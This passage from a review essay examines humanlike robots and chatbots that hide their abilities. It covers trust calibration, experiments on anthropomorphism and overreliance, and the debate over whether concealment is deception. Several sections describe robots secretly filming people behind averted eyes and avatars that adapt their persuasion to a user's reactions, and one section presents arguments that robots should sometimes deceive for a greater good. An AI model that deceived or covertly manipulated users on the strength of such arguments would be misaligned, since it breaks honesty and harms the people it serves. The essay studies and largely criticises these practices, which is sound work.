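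About half of the households in that study suggested that a robot could show it wasn't recording by turning its camera away or tilting it towards the ceiling. Like the averted eyes, this signal would mislead them if another camera kept running. But almost all of them also wanted physical controls such as lens covers and off switches. Several compared the robot to their smart speakers, saying they didn't really believe the speakers had stopped listening until they unplugged them.

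## What happens to trust and reliance?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system for a task and how well the system performs that task, so a person's attitude alone can't show whether their trust is well calibrated. Someone who unplugs a smart speaker because they don't believe it has stopped listening may be too suspicious or may be right, depending on whether the speaker is still listening.

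The belief behind a person's reliance can be wrong in either direction, so it helps to give the error a sign:

gap = believed ability − actual ability

A positive gap means that the person overestimates the system, and a negative gap means that they underestimate it. A gap of zero means that their estimate is correct, even if the system performs badly. For example, someone who correctly believes that a robot is useless at spotting people on stairs, and keeps out of its way there, has well-calibrated trust.

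Suppose Ana shares a kitchen with a robot that carries hot pans. The numbers in this example are invented. Ana will step in front of the robot if she thinks it is less than 10% likely to fail to see her. She will discuss her debts on the phone in the next room if she thinks the robot is less than 20% likely to be able to make out the words.

| | Seeing someone step in from the side | Making out a phone call in the next room |
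|---|---|---|
| Ability Ana believes it has | 95% | 10% |
| Actual ability | 60% | 80% |
| Gap | +35 points | −70 points |
| Risk she thinks she is taking | 5% | 10% |
| Risk she is taking | 40% | 80% |
| What she does | Steps into its path | Speaks freely |

Ana would do neither if she knew the true figures. Her average gap of −17.5 points suggests that she slightly underestimates the robot, but this average hides the overestimate that could get her burned. Whether a gap matters also depends on how much risk she accepts, not just on the gap's size. If the robot saw people 92% of the time, Ana would still overestimate it by three points, but the 8% risk would be within her limit.

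The two mistakes also involve different kinds of reliance. Ana relies on an ability she thinks the robot has when she steps into its path, and on a limit she thinks it has when she talks about her debts on the phone. She could tell a researcher that she doesn't trust the robot at all and still make that call. A questionnaire that asks whether people can rely on a system would not detect this second kind of reliance.

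In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues treat trust as an expectation that another agent is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. They focus on expectations that are too high. Most experiments on humanlike design do the same, so they are more informative about Ana's first mistake than her second.

### Robots with human features

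Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes as a behavioural choice. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that speak in users' own sociolects, gives more weight to whether participants accept a chatbot's suggestion than to how much they say they relied on it. Behaviour can also mislead, as when participants described in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025) followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

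Adding a face to a robot can reduce how much people say they trust it. In *Human-robot interaction*, a survey of robot appearance, 37 people (half the sample) said they would trust the first robot they saw. When they then saw one with a face, 20 of the 37 said they would not trust it or were unsure. Of those who had been unsure about the first robot, 52%, or about 11 people, said they would trust the second, so more people seem to have lost trust than gained it. But the participants were judging pictures, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

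Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 participants to predict which coloured square a real industrial robot arm was about to reach and pick it on a tablet as quickly as possible. The robot's screen showed some participants stylised eyes that looked at the correct square, while others saw arrows or a screen without cues. Those who saw the eyes looked at the correct square sooner than those without cues, but neither eyes nor arrows significantly improved participants' predictions or trust. Of the 14 people who saw the eyes, 11 said they had used them only sometimes or never.

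The researchers then explained the cues to participants in advance and ran the experiment twice more, with 42 people each time. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) report that the eyes now sped up predictions, from an average of 4.4 seconds to 3.7 in the first study and from 4.1 to 3.6 in the second. However, people did not report trusting the robot more because of the eyes. In the first study, after a block of trials without errors, average trust was 3.75 out of 5 both with the eyes and without any cue.

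The eyes also barely made the robot seem human. Participants who saw the eyes rated the robot's appearance 18 out of 100 for human likeness in the first study and 8 in the second, and these ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of eyes that give useful information than about the effects of resembling a person.

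A larger experiment, the second in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how much 423 people online relied on bad advice during a simulated drone mission. They decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. One version of the robot had a humanlike body, facial expressions and gestures. Another was a camera-equipped machine that gave the same spoken responses, and the third was the same machine with its verdicts shown in a text box.

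Participants changed their answer 67.9% of the time when the humanlike robot disagreed, 68.9% when the talking machine did, and 65.1% when the machine with the text box did. The small difference between the two interactive robots and the one with the text box was statistically significant, but a humanlike body added nothing to the effect of speech. People relied heavily on all three, even though the robots had said they could make mistakes. Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 41% after a robot disagreed.

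Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way to it, but they did not rate the humanlike robot as significantly more intelligent than the others. Perceived competence seems to have mattered more than human form. The comparison may understate the effect of a humanlike voice, because even the machine with the text box explained the task aloud at the start.

These results don't rule out larger effects elsewhere. Malle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted humanoid robots more than mechanical ones and were more likely to take their advice. A humanlike body may matter more when the task is social, such as judging someone's intentions.

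### Humanlike chatbots

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the humanlike qualities of a language model's output as the most fundamental of the model characteristics that can lead to overreliance. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) suggest a mechanism: humanlike features encourage trust and attachment, which may lead users to give up privacy or become open to manipulation.

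*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between humanlike design and trust. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food, knowing that it was an AI system. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and its sociability. The version with the more humanlike presentation had a human name and emoji, used informal language and varied its response speed to imitate a person. The more sociable version was warmer and tried harder to build a relationship.

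People who talked to the most humanlike version of the chatbot rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who talked to the least humanlike version rated theirs. They also sent more messages. But in a game with real rewards, where participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, the two groups entrusted almost exactly the same amount (d = 0.002). Further tests ruled out anything larger than a small effect, so the study wasn't simply too small to detect a larger one.

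Participants did not rate the humanlike version as more competent or intelligent, which may explain why they did not trust it more. The overall result may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with humanlike presentation but low sociability reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these country results as exploratory because each group had only about 100 people per country.

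The variable response speed hid how fast the system could answer, a small example of the concealment Turing imagined. However, it was combined with the name, emoji and slang, so the experiment can't isolate the delay's effect. The trust game also measures something narrower than reliance in daily life. Someone might entrust a chatbot with no more points than before but still follow its medical advice, or tell it more than they intended. The researchers deliberately avoided such sensitive subjects and did not test voices or bodies.

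The way other people describe a chatbot can change what mental capacities we think it has, even if the chatbot stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities. The survey covered 40 capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. A higher rating isn't always a mistake, because some systems do remember things.

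In a second study with 604 people, Chen and colleagues also examined how participants used a model's answers to factual questions. A video presenting models as machines made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, but the video presenting them as companions had the clearest effect on beliefs about a model's mind. A change in those beliefs therefore doesn't reliably predict how people will use a system.

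### Why uneven ability makes calibration hard

People often judge a person's abilities from a small sample. Someone who can tutor a child can presumably also tell if the child is choking. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot may be able to tutor a child but not recognize choking, because its abilities don't build on each other as a person's do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

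Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and miscounting objects. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types that were easier for people were generally harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

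Someone who judges a model as they would judge a person could trust it too much or too little. They may trust it to count the pills in a photograph because they watched it solve a difficult logic problem. If it then miscounts the pills, they may assume that it could never work out an illness from their emails, so the failure can hide a superhuman capability.

Trying out an AI system helps a user predict its failures less than it would with a person. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four close variants. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one variant and got the others right every time. A user who tests a model on one picture of mugs therefore learns little about whether it will fail on a very similar one. The five best models averaged 86% when a group counted as correct only if they answered all four variants correctly four times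 each.

Users can't rely on a model's tone to spot errors either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even frequent hedging may not help users pick out the errors.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these questions don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. People also get some "easy" questions wrong. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. The models worked from still images without tools, so the results don't show how well a household robot with depth sensors would perform.

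Other tests also suggest that ability is uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but trailed a weaker model at perceiving colour. The eight models tested before Astra was added all failed on 62% of the counting questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which used models from the first half of the year, the best model solved 11% of tasks that involved repeatedly searching or following parts of an image, while three people averaged 96%.

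### Persuasion by humanlike agents

A system that is better at persuasion than its user realises also has a hidden capability. Ana might treat a friendly avatar's product recommendation as casual advice and be less guarded than she would be with a salesperson.

In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) argue that chatbots built on language models, which they call "anthropomorphic agents", can write persuasively and with apparent empathy, adopt personas and infer what people believe. Users may then trust a chatbot enough to reveal personal information, which makes it easier for the chatbot to influence them. Peter and colleagues call the appeal of such systems "anthropomorphic seduction" and think telling users they are talking to an AI won't be enough to counter it.

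Researchers have demonstrated parts of this argument. Peter and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4 wrote more persuasively and empathetically than people, and Anthropic research in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when it could make things up. But their example of a trusted companion slipping product recommendations into a conversation is a forecast. The trust game also gives some reason to doubt that a humanlike manner is enough to win trust, though it doesn't refute the whole argument, because good arguments can persuade people without making them trust the speaker more.

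In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI describes how an avatar could adjust how it persuades a user during a conversation. He compares the process to a thermostat. The avatar tries to influence the user, detects the reaction and changes its approach, repeating these steps to get closer to its goal. For example, it would talk about performance if a customer showed interest when it mentioned a car's engine, and stop talking about the sound system if their attention drifted.

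In Rosenberg's account, the humanlike form makes this exchange unequal. The avatar can observe the customer's face and voice, while its own expressions are fabricated and reveal nothing about what it is doing. It can also appear as a different character each time. The customer would think they were meeting a series of strangers, but the same system would have a record of which arguments had worked before.

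Most of this is a forecast about what companies could build, and Rosenberg often writes that such systems are "likely". Detecting a user's reaction also depends on emotion recognition, which may not be accurate enough. Without a camera, an agent could still run a cruder version of the loop by responding to what the user says.

Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* cites a 2024 experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence of persuasion. People who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Odds differ from percentages, so if 30% of people had moved towards a human opponent, for example, about 44% would have moved towards GPT-4.

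The 81.7% figure comes from debates in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent. Without that information, its advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment supports the concern that a system can use personal information to persuade someone. It didn't test an avatar that reads faces, or compare a humanlike interface with a plain one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may be more persuasive.

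### When people find out

None of these experiments let participants get used to a robot and then revealed that it could see behind itself all along. The later robot-eye studies come closest because they tested what happens to trust when a humanlike cue turns out to be misleading.

In the middle block of each study, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square in two of the 14 trials. The table shows average trust in the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5.

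| Robot's display | Before the errors | After the block with errors | After 12 more correct trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| Arrows | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| No cue | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |

Just two misleading trials caused a large drop in trust, and most of the lost trust came back within minutes. The second study found a similar pattern. After the errors, participants also took longer to predict where the arm would go. Trust fell more with eyes than with arrows in both studies (1.39 points versus 0.96 in the first, and 1.28 versus 0.82 in the second). Each group had only 14 people, and the reported tests compared all three groups together, so they don't establish a difference between eyes and arrows. If the difference is real, it might mean that people react more strongly when a humanlike cue misleads them.

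Trust may not recover as easily after someone discovers a hidden camera. Participants in the experiment could watch the eyes point to the right square 12 times in a row. But a person who has learned that a robot recorded them while its eyes were turned away can't see whether it has stopped, because further months of polite behaviour would look the same whether or not the camera was still on.

The discovery could also affect different kinds of trust in opposite ways. A robot that fails to see a cup disappoints someone who thought it was competent. Akbulut and colleagues describe similar frustration among users of voice assistants, who expect competence and then find out how limited the system is. If the robot turns out to have seen everything, it is more competent than its owner thought, but the owner may doubt its maker's sincerity or feel betrayed. A questionnaire with only the question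 "Do you trust the system?" would mix trust in competence with trust in sincerity.

People may keep using a system even if what they discover about it makes them uncomfortable, especially if they find it useful, as the ChatGPT users' mixed reactions to inferences about themselves suggest. Researchers could test this better by telling half of a robot's users about its rear camera after a few weeks, then comparing where people in both groups stand around the robot, what they say near it and whether they keep it switched on.

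## Is concealment a form of deception, and when is it wrong?

A household that discovers a hidden camera in its robot may feel betrayed. Danaher argues that a robot that hides a capacity from its user may really have betrayed them. Other writers condemn hidden capacities for different reasons or allow more exceptions, and some doubt that humanlike cues necessarily deceive anyone.

### Danaher's betrayal argument

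Danaher's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end.
2. A robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera records does exactly this. People expect averted eyes to mean that nobody is watching, and the recording serves some other purpose, such as market research.
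3. Close relationships carry special duties of loyalty, and someone who secretly works against the other person's interests betrays them.
4. People can have close relationships of this kind with companion robots.
5. A companion robot that hides a capacity and uses it against its user's interests therefore betrays that user.

The argument's second step already concludes that the robot deceives. But deception isn't always wrong, and Danaher accepts that a good enough purpose can excuse it. He thinks a company collecting marketing data would struggle to find such a purpose, while a government trying to predict a terrorist attack might have a better case. Deception that is also a betrayal is harder to excuse, because people owe more to a friend than to a stranger.

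Danaher takes this idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thick relations from thin ones. A sale is a thin relation, with limited duties that a contract can spell out. Thick relations, such as those between family or friends, depend on shared history, belonging and shared meaning, which Margalit calls the "glue". Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving the betrayed person good reason to rethink what the relationship meant. Betrayal usually involves a third party, such as the lover in an affair. In the robot's case, it is whoever benefits from the recording.

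The conclusion covers only capacities that work against the user. If a robot looked away but kept a camera running to detect falls, and never sent the video anywhere, its eyes would still give a false signal, but it would be much less clear whether the robot had betrayed anyone.

### Can a robot be close enough to betray someone?

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Danaher defends it partly by pointing to how companies sell robots. He argues that a company that markets a robot as a friend or carer shouldn't escape the duties of that role just because its product is a machine. He also thinks that robots can create the glue themselves by sharing moments with people, laughing with them and helping them out. He doesn't claim this for every robot, and says a robot barista, for example, may never get beyond a thin relation.

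Margalit suggests that only humans can have thick relations. If a robot stores years of conversations without caring about any of them, its owner shares that history with nobody. Danaher replies with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot's outward behaviour is enough to decide how people should treat it. Nobody can observe a partner's love directly, so people judge it by what the partner does, and Danaher would apply the same standard to robots. One cue isn't enough evidence. Painted eyes, for example, don't show that a robot can see, but someone could check whether it follows them around the room or can describe their clothes. If a robot's signs of affection are complete and consistent enough, Danaher thinks people are justified in treating the affection as genuine.

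Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour can't settle such questions by itself. He imagines someone who doubts their partner's love because the partner refuses to marry them, even though the partner shows every other sign of love and brain scans support it. In another version, the couple marry and the partner becomes less affectionate, but the doubts disappear. In a third, the couple separate and the partner treats someone new exactly the same way, including refusing to marry, but the new person has no doubts. The same behaviour leads two people to opposite conclusions. One of them may be wrong, but to find out which, they would have to ask why the partner behaves that way.

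Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, makes a similar point about the moral status of robots. He argues that the strongest version of ethical behaviourism depends on finding the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, and so has to account for what is going on inside the robot. The best explanation of a companion robot's warmth may be that its maker wanted to keep customers.

Musiał also describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's objection that behaviour may give us reason to believe that someone is our friend, but we value the friendship for what lies behind the behaviour. Danaher has since agreed that inner states matter, but maintains that behaviour is our only evidence for them. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, opposes the idea of human-robot friendship on sociological grounds.

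These objections weaken the claim that a robot can be a friend much more than they weaken the claim that the averted eyes deceive. An engineer can open the case to see whether a second camera is running, but can't check that way whether somebody is in love.

The charge of betrayal may also hold without real friendship. Danaher believes that if all relations between people and robots are fake, we can't easily explain what is especially bad about a robot's betrayal. But an undercover police officer who pretends to be a suspect's friend for two years exploits the suspect's trust in him as a friend, even though the friendship was never real. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the same kind of trust and can abuse it, even if the robot feels nothing. The company is then the betrayer, and the argument no longer needs ethical behaviourism.

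#### Guests and strangers

A dinner guest has no shared history with the host's robot, so the betrayal argument gives the guest no special protection. It might even favour the host. Danaher expects that robots will sometimes deceive outsiders for their users' sake, as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. A host who asked a robot to film guests secretly could defend the filming as this kind of loyalty. The guest would have to rely on the ordinary rule that deception needs a good enough purpose.

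Danaher offers an alternative to friendship. Robots, or the companies behind them, could have duties similar to the fiduciary duties that require lawyers, trustees and company directors to be loyal to a client, a beneficiary or a company. Fiduciary duties come from the role, so nobody has to show that the two sides are close.

He sees two drawbacks. Fiduciary duties currently cover a narrow range of professional relationships, so somebody would have to extend them, and relying on them alone would overlook the benefits of letting robots into people's closer relationships. The first is a practical problem, and the second matters only to someone who already agrees with Danaher about robot friendship. A fiduciary duty seems a more natural fit than friendship for a personal agent that reads its user's email and spends their money. But the agent would owe that duty to its user, so the duty wouldn't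 protect the guest either.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

*Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) classifies the basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms each can cause. It draws on the theory of boundary management and on philosophical work about prediction and perception. Leong and Selinger wanted to protect consumers, and their argument doesn't depend on how close anyone is to a robot.

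As Danaher summarises Leong and Selinger's concern, humanlike features automatically prompt people to expect humanlike behaviour, and anyone who knows that the machine has an ability no person has can exploit that mistake. They therefore want a robot to signal what it is doing and where it doesn't work as a human would. According to *Block that metaphor*, they hoped engineers would use the taxonomy in "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protections into a product from the start.

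Danaher objects to treating hiding a capacity and faking one as the same thing. The distinction may not matter much to an engineer trying to protect people's boundaries, because both can leave people wrong about who is watching. It matters more in deciding how serious the wrong is. A robot that says it missed its owner and one that secretly films its owner both use humanlike cues, but most people would find the filming much harder to excuse.

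### Deception without intention

Sharkey and Sharkey, two robot ethicists whose work Babel and colleagues draw on, argue that deception can occur even if nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief rather than on whoever caused it. For example, dark peppered moths escape predators on sooty trees through camouflage that evolved without any moth planning it. Similarly, toy companies make dolls for children, but some people with dementia mistake a doll for a real baby and give up their own bed for it.

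On this view, whether deception is wrong depends on the harm to individuals and society, so good intentions don't always excuse it. A robot pet that comforts an elderly person may be worth having, but a robot that draws a child away from human company may not be. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deception they should have foreseen.

Most of their examples involve people who expect too much of a robot, such as a child who thinks it cares or a school that trusts it to judge pupils' behaviour. But their reasoning also applies to people who confide in a robot without realising it may pass on what they say.

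The main attraction of this view is that a person with a complaint doesn't have to prove what the company intended. Dozens of people may have worked on a robot's face, cameras and software without any of them thinking about how the parts would look together. But on this view it is harder to fault a robot that secretly records video and deletes it unwatched, unless the loss of privacy itself counts as a harm, while Danaher could still object to the false signal.

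### Does a humanlike shape deceive on its own?

A robot with eyes at the front and a camera at the back may never actively signal anything false, but someone standing behind it may still assume it can't see them.

According to Sharkey and Sharkey, a person who underestimates what a robot can sense has been deceived if the robot's appearance caused the false belief. Experiments can test whether appearance has this effect, but so far none has shown that a humanlike face does.

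Danaher's definition is harder to satisfy. Axelsson and Shevlin describe a humanlike appearance as a body shape with a head, a face, a torso, arms and legs. Eyes at the front of a head may lead people to expect that a robot can see forwards, but it's debatable whether they also imply that it can't see backwards. The definition also requires an ulterior end. If the maker chose the face because buyers liked it, the face is there to sell robots, and people's mistakes about the rear camera don't help with that. The face would serve an ulterior end if the maker kept it because people speak more freely behind the robot.

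Babel and colleagues go further and count a robot's human face as deceptive because the robot isn't human. This seems hasty, since someone can look at a Unitree G1's head without thinking the robot is a person. They also describe deception as a deliberate act, yet apply the term to humanlike design whether or not the designer meant to mislead anyone.

Bridewell and Isaac argue in *Reasoning About Deceit* that people without ulterior motives should be able to resolve an apparent disagreement through clarification or education. This suggests a practical test for robot makers, since a company with nothing to gain from a misunderstanding should be happy to clear it up. The robot's shape alone may be innocent when the robot goes on sale. But if the company learns that customers misread the shape and says nothing because their ignorance is useful, the innocent explanation no longer holds.

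### Deception for a greater good

Bridewell and Isaac argue that people should want robots to be able to deceive. As Danaher explains their account, every conversation has standing norms, which are shared expectations such as telling the truth and keeping to the point. Someone deceives by breaking these norms for an ulterior end, so even a true statement can deceive. If a visitor asked a robot whether it was filming and it answered "My eyes are closed", the answer could be true while its chest camera recorded everything.

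An ulterior end can also be better than the norm it overrides. Most people admire those who lied to the Nazis about Jews hiding in their homes, and would want a robot in that position to lie too. In ordinary life, a friend who asks about their terrible poem may prefer to hear "you must have put a lot of work into it". A robot that always gave its honest opinion would be hard to live with. Bridewell and Isaac conclude that deception is acceptable when it serves a greater good, such as getting along with people.

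Some evidence suggests that people already judge robots by the results of their actions more than they do other people. Danaher mentions this research but doesn't think it settles much. The studies used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, which are very different from life with a companion robot, and they show what people think rather than what they ought to think.

The argument for tact is convincing, but it justifies concealing what a robot has heard, not what it can hear. Suppose a couple quarrel and their housekeeper pretends not to have heard. They know she could have heard them, so her pretence only leaves them unsure whether she did. A robot could be just as tactful after its owners had learned that it can hear through the kitchen wall, so someone can welcome white lies from robots and still object to hidden microphones.

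It's also unclear who should decide what counts as a greater good. The company that benefits from a hidden capacity is a poor judge of whether the benefit justifies hiding it. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man to send and Roxane falls in love without knowing whose words she is reading. A good purpose also isn't enough by itself. If a camera would detect falls just as well after the robot had told everyone about it, fall detection doesn't justify keeping the camera secret.

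#### Matching the deception to the reason

Babel and colleagues try to say how good a reason has to be. The more a system claims to be like a person, the more justification they require:

| Level | What the system claims | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | Cleaning, delivery, and search and rescue |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | Most applications |
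| 2 | Aims of its own | Where there is a strong reason, such as helping children learn |
| 3 | A self, with feelings and desires | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

A few words can move a system from one level to another. A robot vacuum cleaner is normally at Level 0, but if it says "I love to vacuum!" it jumps to Level 3. If it then adds that it was joking and that robots can't love things, it drops to Level 1.

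One of their examples shows why a company might want to move up the scale. In an earlier experiment, a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It sometimes said that its computer vision system had counted them, and sometimes that it would be happy if the person used its guess. The appeal to happiness, a feeling the robot lacked, was significantly more persuasive than the appeal to computer vision, an ability it really had.

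The scale works best for this kind of false claim and doesn't cover hidden sensors. Babel and colleagues do require consent at every level, and they want more than a clause in a user agreement. The machine and the user would discuss who is involved, what the system is for, which methods it may use and what could go wrong. That discussion could easily cover hidden sensors, but it would include only the system and its user or the user's guardian, so a guest would again be left out.

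### Cues that need no false belief

Critics of humanlike robots often assume that they work by creating false beliefs. Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and elderly people relate to robots, writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling" and considers a relationship with an affectionate robot an illusion.

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, reject the assumption that people who talk about a machine as if it had a mind believe it has one. They imagine someone who lends a friend a jigsaw and warns that it is "a bit temperamental". The owner doesn't believe the saw has moods and is only telling the friend to be careful. People who talk about a car or computer as if it had intentions are often doing something similar. They have noticed that they need to adjust to how the machine behaves, and they use the language they know best for that.

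Damiano and Dumouchel also apply this to emotions. One person's smile can change another's mood directly, without either of them working out what the other feels. A robot that reacts to people's expressions can take part in this kind of exchange, and its owner can respond warmly without believing it has feelings. If the owner has no false belief, it's hard to see how the robot has deceived them.

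They also object to condemning all humanlike robots as frauds, because this hides the differences that matter most. A robot that helps autistic children practise social skills and a sex robot with a "rape option" both simulate something, but calling both fake doesn't explain why one might be worth building and the other is disturbing.

This is a strong reply to the view that every friendly robot is a lie, but it is less help to the maker of the robot with the averted eyes. A person may relax automatically when the eyes turn away and get dressed in front of the camera without ever forming a belief about it. Damiano and Dumouchel value humanlike cues because they help people and robots coordinate, and here coordination has failed because the person responded to apparent privacy that the robot didn't provide. Danaher reads their view as leaving room to criticise cues that conceal ulterior motives.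 His own definition also fits this case well, because it depends on expectations and doesn't require a conscious belief.

### What people condemn and whom they blame

The 498 participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* each rated one of the three stories about robots, then wrote how they would justify what the robot did and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

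| Story | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) | Gave a common justification | Blamed nobody besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lies to comfort a woman with Alzheimer's disease | 62.4 | +22.7 | 58% | 79% |
| Robot claims to be in pain | 60.4 | −39.3 | 27% | 75% |
| Robot secretly films a visitor | 78.3 | −74.6 | 24% | 20% |

The comforting lie fits Bridewell and Isaac's view. Participants found it about as deceptive as the claim of pain, but on average they approved of it, usually because it spared the woman's feelings or prevented harm. People can evidently recognise deception and still think it justified.

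Fifty-eight participants said that nothing could justify the filming, compared with 38 for the claim of pain and 10 for the lie. Those who tried to excuse the filming mostly mentioned burglaries and safety, and some suggested that the robot was checking the quality of its own work.

The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the filming as a betrayal, as Danaher's theory would predict. But the robot was a housekeeper in a rented home, where a visitor would hardly have had time to build a thick relation with it, and participants still condemned the filming. This supports Danaher's claim that hiding a capacity is worse than faking one, but it also suggests that friendship isn't needed to explain why.

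The claim of pain is a difficult case for Danaher, who thinks this type of so-called deception usually isn't deception. Because philosophers disagree so much, the researchers had expected more people to be unsure whether it was deceptive, but they found no significant difference between the stories. However, the robot's complaint also meant that a colleague had to take over its work, and participants may have objected to that rather than to the claim of pain itself. Danaher could add that one complaint is far too little behaviour to establish that a robot feels pain.

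Some of the ratings may be about something other than the intended deception. When the researchers asked which behaviour participants had been thinking of, only 60% of those who read about the filming explicitly named the recording. The figures for the lie and the claim of pain were 64% and 72%.

Participants also disagreed that the robot was the only deceiver. In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property as deceptive, while 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. According to the paper's abstract, people trace this kind of deception to designers more than to the robot, but here participants mainly named the owner. They may have thought the owner had put the robot there to watch visitors. A story about a manufacturer secretly collecting video from the owner's bedroom might have produced very different answers.

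In the other stories, people were less likely to name a deceiver other than the robot, even when they knew that somebody had programmed it. Among those who mentioned programming, 62% in the pain story and 43% in the Alzheimer's story named no other deceiver. The paper compares this with research by Gratch and Fast, in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students placed less blame on an AI agent that somebody had programmed in advance than on an avatar they believed a person was controlling live. People may therefore blame a company less for deceiving them through a robot than they would blame an employee for telling them the same thing in person.

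## What are the reasons for keeping capabilities out of sight?

A company may hide what its machine can do, with no wish to deceive anyone, because it wants a product that people can use without reading a manual. It may also worry that talk of superhuman abilities would put them off.

### Familiar cues

In *Google Duplex*, Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) argued for familiar cues in Duplex, an AI system that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. They complained that automated phone systems force callers to adjust to the machine, and wanted people to speak to Duplex normally, "like they would to another person". Restaurants could take its bookings without training their staff, and people who were hard of hearing or didn't speak the local language could have it phone for them.

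Duplex said "hmm" and "uh" to signal that it was still processing what it had heard. Google's engineers also found that slowing some replies, such as those to complicated sentences, made the conversation feel more natural. According to the Daily Herald, the company added the hesitations after realising that people were more likely to hang up without them.

Someone who hears "hmm" knows to wait, so the sound is useful even when a machine makes it. But it also makes it harder to tell that the caller is a machine. VentureBeat's *How human Google Duplex sounds* reports that Google later promised Duplex would introduce itself. Duplex could do that and still say "hmm", so it didn't have to conceal its identity to be easy to talk to.

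Most products hide how they work without wronging anyone. A refrigerator doesn't alert its owner when the compressor starts, and few owners would want it to. A robot that described its laser sensor every time it entered the kitchen would interrupt people, and they would soon stop listening.

Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human can also upset them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo about rules that make chatbots give these reminders repeatedly. People who have relationships with chatbots already know they aren't human, and the researchers argue that reminding an isolated person may make them feel more alone. The researchers want more study of when reminders help.

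The argument is about repeated reminders of what a chatbot is. A single notice that the chatbot stores conversations wouldn't tell a lonely user that their companion isn't real, although it might make them confide in the chatbot less.

### Do superhuman abilities feel threatening?

For *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 people in the US a documentary-style video about robots. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android that looks like the engineer who built it, or the much less humanlike Nao. In some versions, the robot and the narrator claimed that such robots could beat people at tasks like weightlifting and chess, while in others they said only that the robots could do these tasks.

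When participants heard that the robots could outperform people, those who saw the android found robots more threatening and supported robotics research less than those who saw Nao. Without that claim, the two groups did not differ significantly in how threatening they found robots.

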